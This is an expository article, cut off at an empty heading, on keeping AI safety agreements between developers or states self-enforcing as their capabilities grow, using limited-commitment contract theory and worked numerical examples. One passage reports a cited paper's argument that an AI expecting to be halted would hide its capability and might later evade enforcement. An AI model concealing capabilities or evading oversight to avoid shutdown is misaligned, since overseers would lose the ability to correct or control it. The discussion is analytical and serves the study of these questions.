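# Keeping AI safety agreements worth complying with as the parties' capabilities grow

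## What does it take for a safety agreement to hold at every date?

In an AI safety agreement, companies or countries promise one another that their AI systems will meet certain requirements, or that they will advance those systems more slowly than they could. The idea gained prominence in September 2026, when the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). No court or world government enforces most of these promises, so they last only while the parties find them worth keeping. Economists have studied such promises for decades, mostly between employers and workers or lenders and borrowers. With AI, the parties' relative strength can change a great deal while an agreement is in force.

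Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, are about equally strong. They agree that neither will sell a system for designing DNA sequences unless a check shows that the risk of it producing a pathogen is below a certain limit. The check costs each firm some revenue, but each still gains on balance because a disaster at either firm would ruin the market for both. Two years later, Alder leads that market. Its customers would pay a great deal for a more capable system that cannot pass the check, and Birch is too far behind to respond with a comparable one. The agreement hasn't changed, and neither firm lied when it signed, but Alder would do better from now on without it. Could the two firms have written an agreement that each would always do better by keeping?

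### What the parties bargain over

A safety specification states precisely what an AI system must and must not do or cause, so that someone can check the system against it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines the specification with a world model and a verifier in a framework called guaranteed safe AI. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change the world, including the uncertainty, and the specification defines which of those changes are acceptable. The verifier then produces evidence that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right. At best this evidence is a formal proof, but it can be something weaker, such as a bound on the probability of a violation. One of the paper's examples is close to the case of Alder and Birch. In that example, the world model relates molecular structures to disease,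 and the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxins. The AI system has to verify for each sequence that the risk of harmful use stays under a conservative bound.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy with a proof covering $n$ steps will satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. The specification is also hard to write. People disagree about what counts as "harm", for example, and a measurable stand-in for it may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it. Developers still rely mainly on testing, so an agreement signed today would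 mostly refer to test results and would do little to reduce the temptation to leave it.

Somebody also has to decide where to set the bound, since mathematics does not determine it. A strict bound costs more for the firm whose products are closest to it, and a country that fears falling behind will trade risk against speed differently from one that is comfortably ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally set by collective deliberation. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this framework, and its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), went further by inviting research on "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders with irreconcilable goals and risk tolerances. The problem is still open, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists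 specification with multiple stakeholders as a research area. In the ARIA programme's thesis as of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann judges that timely international consensus on running powerful AI only behind such checks has become less likely.

The standard model of such a bargain is the one that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Let $u_i(x)$ be what party $i$ gets from agreement $x$, and $d_i$ what it gets if the talks fail. The pair $(d_1, d_2)$ is the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over that point:

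$$\max_{x}\ \big(u_1(x)-d_1\big)\big(u_2(x)-d_2\big), \qquad u_i(x)\ge d_i .$$

When the parties divide a fixed total and can transfer shares of it to each other, the formula gives each party its own disagreement payoff, $d_i$, plus half of what remains after both disagreement payoffs are subtracted. With 100 to divide and disagreement payoffs of 20 each, Alder and Birch get 50 each. If Alder could get 50 on its own and Birch still only 20, Alder would get 65 and Birch 35. The formula uses the disagreement payoffs from a single date, so a split fixed on that date can later give a growing party less than it could get alone.

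### The condition, and why signing is too weak a test

To compare staying with leaving, one has to add up benefits that arrive in different years. The discount factor, $\delta$, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on next year's benefit relative to the same benefit this year. At $\delta = 0.9$, a benefit of 10 a year forever, starting now, is worth $10/(1-0.9) = 100$. The continuation value is the discounted total of what a party expects from a given date onward:

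$$W_i(t)=\sum_{s=t}^{\infty}\delta^{\,s-t}\,u_i(s).$$

The sum excludes anything the party gained before date $t$, so having had two good years gives Alder no reason to stay for a third.

For AI, the sum must also weight each future profit by the probability that no disaster has happened by then. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that leaves an agreement in order to race makes a disaster more likely, which reduces the later terms in its own sum.

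The outside option, $D_i(t)$, is the best a party can get by leaving the agreement, counted from the date it leaves. It differs from the disagreement point, which belongs to the day of the bargain. A firm that walks out after two years takes with it whatever it built and learned in the meantime, and perhaps a damaged reputation. The central condition is then

$$W_i(t)\ \ge\ D_i(t)\qquad\text{for every party } i \text{ and every date } t .$$

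To hold at every date, a safety agreement must satisfy the dynamic participation constraint, which means that each party must always do at least as well by keeping the agreement as by breaking it. This constraint matters under limited commitment, when a party can promise future conduct but nobody can bind it to the promise. An agreement that each party keeps because it benefits from doing so, with no outside enforcer, is called self-enforcing. In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts Redux*, Thomas and Worrall (2023) look back on their 1988 model of an employer and a worker under limited commitment.

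A party deciding whether to sign needs only $W_i(0)\ge D_i(0)$. This can hold even if the condition fails in year two, because the total at signing combines good early years with bad later ones. But Birch's $W(0)$ includes benefits that depend on Alder's restraint in year two and after. If Birch can foresee that Alder will leave, it can't count on those benefits and may be better off not signing. The later constraints therefore affect whether anyone signs, as well as how long the agreement lasts.

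Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, gives a worked case from the labour market. Each period an employer pays a wage $w$ for work that costs the worker effort $e$. The worker can pocket the wage and shirk. The employer finds out at the end of the period, and from then on the worker gets only $v$ per period. The worker stays honest if

$$\sum_{s=t}^{\infty}\delta^{\,s-t}(w_s-e_s)\ \ge\ w_t+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,v .$$

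The left side is $W$ and the right side is $D$. Suppose the wage is 10, the effort costs 4 and the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.9. Honest work is then worth 6 a year, or 60 in total after discounting. Shirking is worth $10+9v$, where $v$ is what life outside pays each year. The worker therefore stays honest as long as $v$ is below about 5.6. This threshold is lower than 6 because the shirker collects one full wage without any effort. The worker must also be patient enough, since Ray notes that no self-enforcing agreement exists if the discount factor is too low.

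A party's outside option also depends on what the others do after it leaves. Suppose Birch threatens to race with no safety checks at all if Alder quits. If Birch would lose by carrying out the threat, Alder can ignore it, and Alder's real $D$ is higher than the threat implies. Game theorists rule out empty threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party has a plan and no party gains by switching plans on its own after any possible course of events, even one the plans would never produce. Fudenberg and Koh require this of the two AI firms in their model. For most of their analysis, they also restrict the firms to simpler plans that depend only on current capabilities and progress on safety work, not on who did what earlier.

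### Why courts and treaties add little

An ordinary commercial contract mostly avoids this problem because the party that breaks it pays damages, which lower $D$ until staying is the better choice. Rival AI developers in the United States cannot count on damages, because their agreement may be illegal. As Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn an agreement among competitors to limit output without hearing any justification for it. A coordinated pause has that form. Felstead points out that the commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection that would make a pause work would also establish the existence and terms of the illegal agreement. Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help, since the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense from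 an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding.

Paying subscribers have filed a proposed class action over the September slowdown, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, but they object to the companies agreeing to do so. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies.

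The law can therefore undermine a pause, because the prospect of triple damages lowers $W$, the value of staying in. An agreement on a common specification seems less exposed to such claims if it leaves each firm free to develop at its own speed, and one of the Chamber's contributors thought that a standard-setting body could handle safety within existing law. Felstead argues that a statute requiring developers to stop at given thresholds would remove most of the difficulty, because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy, but he sees no sign that such a statute is imminent.

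Countries do not face antitrust suits, but no court can compel them to keep an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty among the NATO states and China that caps the computing power used to train an AI. It assumes that the signatories have no technical means of halting one another's development, which leaves reputation as the great powers' main reason to comply. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot cite changed circumstances to leave a treaty unless the change was fundamental and unforeseen. Growth in capability that everybody expected at signing would hardly qualify. But a determined state can leave anyway. The United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, yet North Korea has kept its weapons.

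### Refusing, leaving and cheating

A party can fail to comply with a safety agreement by never joining it, by leaving it openly, or by remaining a member while secretly breaking its terms. Each of these failures needs a different remedy.

A party that refuses to join prefers its disagreement point, meaning what it gets without an agreement, to the offer. The remedy is to offer that party better terms or to make staying out less attractive. Finke, for instance, expects signatories to press other states to sign. Going ahead without the holdout can be worse than doing nothing. In the two-country model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a ceiling on risk in the leading country lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored. With the follower racing, the same ceiling raises the global probability from 80% to 97% in the version where the first country to arrive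 ends the race.

Two years into the agreement, Alder might leave openly. Inspectors don't help against a firm that announces its departure, so Alder's partners have to raise what it expects from staying or reduce what it gains by leaving. Lower compliance costs would help, because Alder would then save less by leaving. Dalrymple and colleagues expect checking each new system to cost far less once good specifications and scalable verification methods exist. A notice period also helps, because the other members can prepare while the departing firm is still bound by the agreement's limits. The period can't be very long, though. Finke recommends four months, about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could leave before an outsider with new chips overtook them.

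Secret cheating benefits a party more than openly leaving the agreement for as long as it lasts, because the other side continues to show restraint. To deter cheating, detection must be fast enough. In the wage example, suppose a worker who leaves gets 5 a year. Honest work is worth 60. Shirking is worth 55 if the employer notices after one year, 59.5 after two and about 63.6 after three, so the same contract holds with an inspection every two years but fails with one every three. Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern among AI firms. The longer a firm can hide its internal capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder restraint is to sustain. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims instead to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that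 complying is the rational choice.

Proofs like those Dalrymple and colleagues describe would help, because a rival can check a proof without trusting the firm that supplied it. But the rival also needs reason to believe that the proof applies to the system actually in use, which Ammann lists as an unsolved problem. And a valid proof about one system is no evidence about another that the firm is training in secret.

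The relevant $D_i(t)$ is therefore the larger of the value of leaving openly and the value of cheating until caught. Generous terms do not automatically lower the value of cheating. In Ray's inequality, the current wage $w_t$ appears on both sides and cancels out, so only what the worker stands to lose later, and not a raise paid today, can keep the worker honest today.

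## Why does a fixed agreement fail when one party grows faster?

A stable agreement is easier to design if the parties' relative strength never changes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers agreements between two major states or blocs, assumes that the current rough balance of power will last if both sides cooperate in good faith. If the balance lasts, terms that suit both sides at signing have a good chance of suiting them later. The example below doesn't assume that it will last.

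### An equal split that fails after a year

Two parties, A and B, gain 10 a year between them for as long as they cooperate. Both have a discount factor of 0.8, so the whole stream is worth $10/(1-0.8)=50$. They agree to split it equally, which gives each of them 5 a year, or 25 in total, whatever year one counts from. If A left, it would get 3 a year, worth 15. B is the one that grows, as Alder did. On its own, B would get 2 in year 0, 4 in year 1 and 6 in every year after that, so leaving becomes more valuable over time:

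$$D_B(0)=2+0.8\times 4+0.8^2\times\frac{6}{1-0.8}=24.4,\qquad D_B(1)=4+0.8\times 30=28,\qquad D_B(2)=\frac{6}{1-0.8}=30 .$$

| Counted from the start of | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, to each party | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A's outside option | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| B's outside option | 24.4 | 28 | 30 |
| Joint gain from cooperating | 10.6 | 7 | 5 |

B signs, because 25 is more than 24.4. A year later the equal split is still worth 25, but leaving is now worth 28, so B leaves. Counted from the day of signing, B's total is $5+0.8\times 28=27.4$ and A's is $5+0.8\times 15=17$. Together they get 44.4, when they could have had 50.

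Year 1 is the first year in which B would rather leave than stay for good. If B can choose when to leave, it does even better by waiting until year 2, because in year 1 it gets 5 inside the agreement and would get only 4 outside. Leaving in year 2 is worth 28.2 to B and 18.6 to A. So a party that is still complying may already be planning to leave.

In year 1, cooperation is worth 50 and the parties' outside options add up to 43, so there are still gains to share. A could give B 28 and keep 22, which is 7 more than A would get alone. The equal split fails because B's share stays at 5 a year while its alternative rises to 6. A schedule that pays B less at first and more later could keep both parties in the agreement. The gain from cooperating shrinks as B grows, though, and if B could earn more than 7 a year alone, no split of 10 would satisfy both.

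### How growth tightens the constraint

In the example, B earns more outside the agreement. An exit cost helps for a while, but a fixed penalty can go out of date just as a fixed share can. Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, subtract each party's cost of quitting from its outside option. An exit cost of 3 would keep B in during year 1, when leaving is worth 28, but by year 2 the cost would have to be 5.

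Growth can also make secret cheating faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both freeze their capabilities, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, one that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' systems is the same on all three dates, so monitoring only that gap would miss the change. The later the cheating starts, the less time the leader has to detect it and respond, which makes cheating more attractive.

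Punishment may also become a weaker deterrent as one party grows. *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) studies price-fixing among firms, which also lasts only while each firm finds it worthwhile. A firm that undercuts the agreed price faces a price war afterwards. But it can still charge the full price to any customers its rivals lack the capacity to serve. In a market of 100 customers, a firm whose rivals can serve 60 is sure of 40 customers even in the harshest price war. If the rivals can serve only 20, it is sure of 80 and has little to fear. A leading AI developer would be in a similar position if its rivals had too few chips to take over its customers.

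A party that pulls far ahead may also stop needing the others to hold back. Suppose 2 of the 5 that B gets each year come from A's restraint, because A would otherwise win some of B's customers. If A falls so far behind that it couldn't win those customers anyway, B keeps the 2 whether or not it stays in the agreement. B's outside option then rises by 2 a year, or 10 in total, even if its own technology hasn't improved.

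### What a stronger party has to lose

A stronger party may also lose more in a disaster, which gives it a reason to stay. Suppose there is no risk of disaster while both parties comply, but if B leaves, each year brings a 5% chance of a disaster that ends all of B's benefits. Getting 6 a year outside the agreement is then worth $6/(1-0.8\times 0.95)=25$ instead of 30, the same as the equal split. Leaving in year 1 is worth only 23. A risk of 5% or more would therefore keep B in the original agreement without changing its share.

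This works only if B's departure creates the risk. If A or some outsider would cause the same disaster anyway, staying doesn't protect B. The risk must also be large enough to outweigh B's gain from leaving. If B could earn 8 a year alone, the same 5% risk would cut its outside option by more, from 40 to about 33, but that is still well above 25. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is high enough, a leading firm may even pause and let its rival catch up.

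The payoffs in *Agreements Have a Clock* show how a bigger stake can change which party is tempted. Let $Y$ be the value a country places on survival and $Z$ the extra value of strategic control, of which it holds a share $\chi$ while both countries comply. A successful breakout gives it all the control. The two payoffs are

$$\text{comply: } (1-p_0)(Y+\chi Z)-d,\qquad \text{break out: } (1-p_1)(Y+Z)-c,$$

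where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of catastrophe, and $d$ and $c$ are the costs of pausing and developing. The paper's illustrative values are $Y=1$, $Z=4$, $p_0=0.1$, $p_1=0.2$, $d=0.2$ and $c=0.8$. A country with half the control gets 2.5 by complying and 3.2 by breaking out, so a breakout would gain it 0.7. If its share grows to 60%, complying is worth 2.86 and a breakout gains it only 0.34. Its rival now has 40%, gets 2.14 by complying and would gain 1.06. In this case the country whose share has shrunk is more likely to cheat.

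### Growth that everyone expects and growth that nobody does

If both parties can foresee B's growth, A knows at signing that B will leave. A may still sign, because one year of cooperation raises its total from 15 to 17. But cooperation might also help B pull ahead. If A could earn only 2 a year after B left, signing would bring its total to only 13, and it would refuse.

Anticipating B's growth also changes how the parties split the total. In a Nash bargain over the whole future, each party gets the value of its outside option plus half of the remaining 10.6, so B gets 29.7 and A gets 20.3. If B receives its share in equal yearly instalments, it gets 5.94 a year, but from year 2 it can get 6 outside the agreement. B then leaves, even though the bargain accounted for all of its growth, because whether it stays depends on when the payments arrive as well as on their total.

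Expected growth can end a partnership before the growth happens. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a partnership in which humans can halt the AI. They halt it when it would later have the most independence and bargaining power. A binding commitment would prevent this, but it has to bind a party that may later be smart enough to evade enforcement. The paper concludes that such a commitment is most likely to work if made while humans still have leverage.

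Often the parties know that growth is possible but not whether it will happen. Suppose B's outside option in year 1 will be worth either 28 or 10, with equal probability. The average is 19, which is below 25, but B will still leave if the option turns out to be worth 28. Thomas and Worrall therefore require both the employer's and the worker's constraints to hold in every state of the world in which the contract continues. The best contract in their model keeps the wage unchanged as long as both sides want to stay. When one side's outside option becomes too attractive, the wage moves just far enough to keep that side in. If no terms would keep both, the contract ends.

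A change the parties never considered is harder to handle because the agreement has no clause for it. They can still renegotiate, and A and B would have 7 to gain from that in year 1. But A has to learn about B's growth in time, and B may prefer to hide it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* points out that even an aligned AI would conceal its capability if it valued continuing and expected to be halted. A company has a similar reason to hide a breakthrough if it expects its rivals to respond with new limits. If it expects them to offer it a larger share instead, it has a reason to exaggerate.

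### When a party can improve its own outside option

So far, B has grown without choosing to, but a company or country can also decide how much effort to put into being able to manage alone. *Recursive Bargaining with Endogenous Threats* (Marimon and Rendahl, 2009) models a partnership that receives one unit of resources each period. One partner decides what fraction to spend on outside activities, such as looking for another job, and the two share the rest. Whenever this partner gets an outside offer that beats the current contract, the other matches it exactly by granting a permanently larger share. Spending on outside activities therefore leaves less to share today but gets this partner a larger share later.

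A version of the earlier example shows why this can benefit a party. Suppose A has matched B's outside option, so from year 2 B gets 6 a year and A gets 4. B can divert 1 of this year's 10 into a project that would raise its outside option by 0.3 a year from next year on. Since B gets 60% of the total, it loses 0.6 this year. If A matches the better outside option, B gains 0.3 a year, worth $0.8\times 0.3/0.2=1.2$ today. B gains 0.6 overall and A loses 1.6, so together they lose 1. An agreement that rewards a party for having a better outside option therefore gives it a reason to improve that option, even when doing so reduces the total.

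Marimon and Rendahl prove that the waste stops within a finite number of periods in a simplified version of their model, with no chance events and with outside investments that last only one period. They assume that no outside offer can be worth as much as having all the partnership's resources forever. Once the investing partner's share is large enough, no outside offer can beat it and further outside spending would only reduce what there is to share, so the partner stops spending.

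That result holds only if the other partner has no usable outside option and makes no such investments of its own. Rival AI developers fit neither assumption. In the example, A leaves if its share falls below 3 a year, so B can't push its own share above 7. If B would still gain from outside spending when its share reaches 7, the partnership may break up before the waste stops.

A ban on this kind of spending would be hard to enforce. Marimon and Rendahl note that investments often take intangible forms, such as learning or research and development, which are difficult to verify. The same research may improve the products an AI company sells under the agreement and prepare the company to leave it.

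One partner's contributions can also increase what the other would get by leaving. Thomas and Worrall (2018), in *Dynamic relational contracts under complete information*, study two partners who each invest in joint production and can each leave with some of the output. The more one invests, the more the other can take, so the best contract sometimes holds one partner's investment below the efficient level to give the other less reason to leave. Sharing research with a rival creates the same difficulty. In the baseline scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader.

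Parties can also bargain over their future power. *Bargaining over power* gives the examples of states exchanging territory in the 1772 partition of Poland and pooling resources in the European Coal and Steel Community. A cap on the computing power used for training has a similar purpose. It slows the growth of what a member could get by leaving the agreement, so the others won't have to offer it as much later to keep it in.

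### Capability and market position

A company can grow in what it is able to do or in what it earns under the agreement, and these two kinds of growth have different effects on its willingness to stay. The price-fixing model of Compte and colleagues separates them by giving each firm a capacity, which is the number of customers it could serve, and an agreed number of customers that it actually serves.

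In the earlier market of 100 customers, each customer is worth 1 a year. A and B can each serve 60 but have agreed to serve 50 each. At a discount factor of 0.8, keeping the agreement is worth 250 to B. Undercutting A would bring B 60 in the first year and then 40 a year in the price war, which is worth $60+0.8\times 200=220$, so B keeps the agreement.

If B expands its capacity to 100 while its agreed share stays at 50, undercutting brings in 100 in the first year and 260 in total, so B leaves. Raising B's agreed share to 62.5 customers, in proportion to its capacity, makes staying worth 312.5, and the agreement holds again. In general, Compte and colleagues find that shares proportional to capacity work best. If the smaller firms together can't serve the whole market, price-fixing with constant market shares needs a discount factor at least equal to the largest firm's fraction of total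 capacity, counting each firm's capacity only up to the size of the market. Here that fraction is $100/160=0.625$.

Growth in market position has the opposite effect on B. Suppose both capacities stay at 60, but B's agreed share rises to 60 customers and A's falls to 40. B has no spare capacity, so it would gain nothing by undercutting. But A gets 200 by staying and $60+0.8\times 200=220$ by undercutting, so A now leaves.

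An AI company's capabilities can be well ahead of its market position because companies often use a model internally before releasing it. Until the release, an agreement that adjusted each company's share according to revenue would not account for the hidden lead that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

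## How can benefits paid later keep a growing party in the agreement?

A and B's agreement failed as B grew, but they can repair it by changing when each benefits. The yearly total can stay at 10, and each party can still expect 25 at signing. For example, B could get 2.6 in year 0, 4 in year 1 and 6 in every later year, with A getting the rest.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
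| B gets this year | 2.6 | 4 | 6 |
| A gets this year | 7.4 | 6 | 4 |
| B's continuation value | 25 | 28 | 30 |
| B's outside option | 24.4 | 28 | 30 |
| A's continuation value | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| A's outside option | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Neither party now gains by leaving at any date. From year 1 on, B does equally well by staying or leaving, so A might offer B slightly more to be safe. A does much better than it would under the equal split, which B would abandon in year 2. B would have preferred to sign the equal split and then leave, but if A expects this, it can insist on the new schedule.

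An agreement can give the party that is tempted to leave more of its benefits later, which economists call backloading. These benefits could be money, market share or anything else the party would lose by leaving.

A promise of later benefits usually depends on the promiser's good faith, but here B's growth gives A a reason to keep it. If A offered only 5 in year 2, B would leave, and A would get 3 a year instead of 4. A also gets most of its gains early, while B can't do much better alone. If the order were reversed, A would have to wait until it was the weaker party and then rely on B's goodwill.

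### Moving the terms as little as possible

Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, derived the rule that wages should change only when one side would otherwise leave. In their model, the worker is averse to risk but the firm is not, and either can leave the contract to trade at a market wage that fluctuates randomly. Each market wage has a range of acceptable contract wages. If the contract wage falls outside the current range, it moves to the nearest edge of that range.

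Suppose the wage falls from one year to the next even though the firm would stay in the contract at a slightly higher second-year wage. The firm could pay slightly less in the first year and slightly more in the second. A worker who dislikes swings in pay will give up more in the first year than the second-year raise costs, so the firm saves money and the worker is no worse off. The original contract therefore wasn't the best one available. By the same argument in reverse, the wage should rise only when the worker would otherwise leave.

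The repaired schedule follows this rule. B's payment starts at 2.6, then rises to 4 in year 1 and 6 in year 2, the lowest payments that keep B in the agreement in those years. The year 1 minimum is lower because B already expects 6 a year from year 2 on. If B had bargained better and started at 5, the rule would keep it at 5 in year 1 and raise it to 6 in year 2. B's total at signing would be 28.2 and A's 21.8. The two schedules are identical from year 2, so B's bargaining skill affects only the years before its outside option forces a change. Thomas and Worrall call this "amnesia", meaning that once a party has reached the point of leaving, the terms no longer depend on what happened earlier. They point out that it holds in models where the parties only share risk, and generally fails when the parties must also choose how much to invest.

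### Bargaining weights that rise with temptation

The same rule has a second form, which is easier to use with many parties. Marcet and Marimon (2009), in *Recursive Contracts*, consider a partnership whose members share risks and invest together, and any member can leave for good and live on its own income. The best agreement maximises a weighted sum of the members' benefits, subject to each member's participation constraint. If $\lambda_i$ is member $i$'s weight, then

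$$\lambda_i(t)=\lambda_i(t-1)+\gamma_i(t),$$

where $\gamma_i(t)$ is the Lagrange multiplier on the member's constraint. The multiplier measures how much the weighted sum would rise if the constraint were slightly looser, and it is zero whenever the member strictly prefers to stay. A member's weight therefore goes up only when it is about to leave. It stays up afterwards, which spreads the extra benefit over many later years.

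If each party values a benefit at the logarithm of its size, each party's share of the total benefit equals its share of the total weight. In the repaired schedule, B's weight starts at about 0.35 times A's, rises to 0.67 times in year 1 and reaches 1.5 times in year 2. Each increase is just large enough to keep B in the agreement. If the parties instead recalculated the best agreement every year using the original weights, they would ignore the promises that had persuaded B to stay.

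The lead in AI may also change hands, and the temptation to leave the agreement would move with it. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) studies two people whose incomes fluctuate around the same average. Each helps the other in good years because they expect help in bad ones. In one example, either person is equally likely to receive the whole of that year's income, an amount $c$ is worth $\sqrt{c}$, and the discount factor is 0.5. The person with the income gets 1.41 from sharing equally forever and 1.5 from never sharing, so they would refuse to share equally. They would still agree to an arrangement in which whoever has the income gives up 36% of it. At a discount factor of 0.6, they would also agree to share equally, because sharing equally is now worth 1.77 and never sharing 1.75.

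Kocherlakota shows that when no full sharing arrangement is sustainable, the terms keep shifting in favour of whoever is doing well at the time. A party that pulls ahead permanently has less reason to be generous, because it doesn't expect to need help itself.

There is some evidence that people follow this kind of rule. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) compared three models with data on household consumption in three Indian villages. The model in which today's help depends on who helped whom in the past did better than one with full insurance and one in which past help has no effect. It explained how consumption responded to changes in income, but it predicted that richer households would consume more than they did. Villagers know each other's circumstances fairly well, but rival AI developers often don't.

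*Optimal Insurance with Limited Commitment in a Finite Horizon* (Jeon, Koo and Park, 2019) models a situation closer to B's. The agent, which could be a person or a small country, has an income that fluctuates but tends to grow, and can leave at any time and live on that income. The paper reports that in earlier versions of the model with no end date, the agent's payment starts well below what it would be if both sides could commit, then rises each time income reaches a new high. The agent's accumulated weight never falls, so a temporary setback doesn't cancel earlier increases. Unlike A, however, the other side in this model can commit.

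### Why terms can drift towards one party even without growth

B's payments rise because its outside option does. Ray proves that efficient agreements can be backloaded even if outside options never change.

His model has a principal, such as an employer, and an agent, such as a worker. On each date they agree on what each will do and on a transfer between them, and both see afterwards what happened. They have the same discount factor. The principal can refuse to continue at the start of any date but must otherwise honour that date's terms, while the agent can renege at any time. A higher transfer must not increase the value to the agent of reneging by more than it increases the value of complying. The temptation to renege must also affect the agreement on some date, so the parties can't be too patient.

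Ray calls a self-enforcing agreement efficient if no other self-enforcing agreement would make one party better off without hurting the other. He proves that every efficient agreement must, after a finite number of dates, continue in the way that is best for the agent among all such agreements. This holds no matter how much bargaining power the principal had at the start.

In his employment example, $h$ hours of work produce $h$ units of output and cost the worker $e(h)$. The employer pays the worker $w$, so the employer keeps $h-w$ and the worker gets $w-e(h)$. The argument for the theorem in this case has five steps.

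1. The worker puts in fewer hours than would be efficient, because the employer can't trust the worker to do more.
2. Suppose the worker isn't getting the best possible deal from the second year on. The employer must then be expecting some profit from that year on.
3. The employer can therefore promise to pay more in the second year and still want to continue.
4. The promise makes shirking in the first year more costly, since a shirker would lose the extra pay. The worker can credibly agree to work longer in the first year, and the additional output more than covers the cost of the promise.
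5. Both are now better off, so the original agreement wasn't efficient.

Without limits on pay, an efficient agreement therefore gives the worker the best possible deal from the second year on. The worker gets that deal later if pay has to cover the cost of effort every year, because the employer can't cut early pay far enough. Suppose $e(h)=h^2/20$, the discount factor is 0.6 and a worker caught shirking gets 2.25 a year from then on. Ten hours would be efficient, but a self-enforcing agreement can sustain at most nine. If the employer has all the bargaining power, the best agreement is as follows.

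| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Wage | 1.25 | 4.33 | 9 |
| Worker's cost of effort | 1.25 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Employer's profit | 3.75 | 4.67 | 0 |
| Worker's continuation value | 4.63 | 7.71 | 12.38 |

Ray calls years 0 and 1 the initial phase. In this phase, the worker earns little or nothing beyond what compensates for the effort, and continues because of the later rewards. In the mature phase, from year 2, the worker gets the entire gain. The employer's profit rises during the initial phase and then drops to zero, which in this model is what the employer could get elsewhere. If the worker had held all the bargaining power, the mature phase would have started immediately.

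Ray's theorem doesn't directly apply to A and B, because the worker's outside option is fixed and only the worker can renege in the middle of a year. Delaying B's benefits further also wouldn't give A and B more to share, since their yearly total is fixed at 10. B's payments need to rise only as fast as its outside option. But if A's willingness to share research or accept inspections depended on how much it trusted B, both reasons for backloading would apply.

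The assumption about transfers holds for wages, because money that a worker has already received is worth the same after shirking as before. It would fail in an AI agreement if A paid B in technology that was more valuable to B outside the agreement, where B could use it without restrictions. Ray suspects that his results wouldn't generally hold in that case.

For larger groups, Ray conjectures that the terms shift over time in favour of the members who can renege, such as villagers who can migrate more easily than their neighbours. In an AI agreement, those members could be the companies that depend least on the others.

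### When both sides can renege

Backloading still helps when either partner can leave with part of the output, as in Thomas and Worrall's joint-investment model, but only one partner ever has to wait for its benefits. If neither partner cares about risk, the best agreement may begin with a phase in which the partner that starts with the smaller share of the gains consumes nothing. That partner also invests more than is efficient, because the extra output lets it give the other partner more now in return for better terms later. The other partner limits its own investment at first to keep the waiting partner from leaving.

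After a finite time, the agreement settles into a stationary phase that produces the largest total the two can sustain. In that phase, either both partners invest efficiently, or both invest too little and are indifferent between staying and leaving. Thomas and Worrall allow each side's outside option to vary from year to year, but only among a fixed set of possibilities, so their model doesn't cover a party that keeps getting stronger.

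If both partners are at the point of leaving, neither can give anything up when the other's outside option improves. Here A is not at that point, because from year 2 it gets 4 a year and could get 3 alone. It could therefore raise B's payment to 7 if B grew further.

A and B could also prepare for that growth by moving more of B's benefits to later years. If B gets 1 in year 0, 4 in year 1 and 6.5 each year after that, the agreement is still worth 25 to each party at signing. B would stay even if its earnings outside the agreement rose to 6.5 a year from year 2 onwards. A would get 9, then 6, then 3.5 each year, which is still better for it than leaving.

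### Parties that won't pay or can't wait

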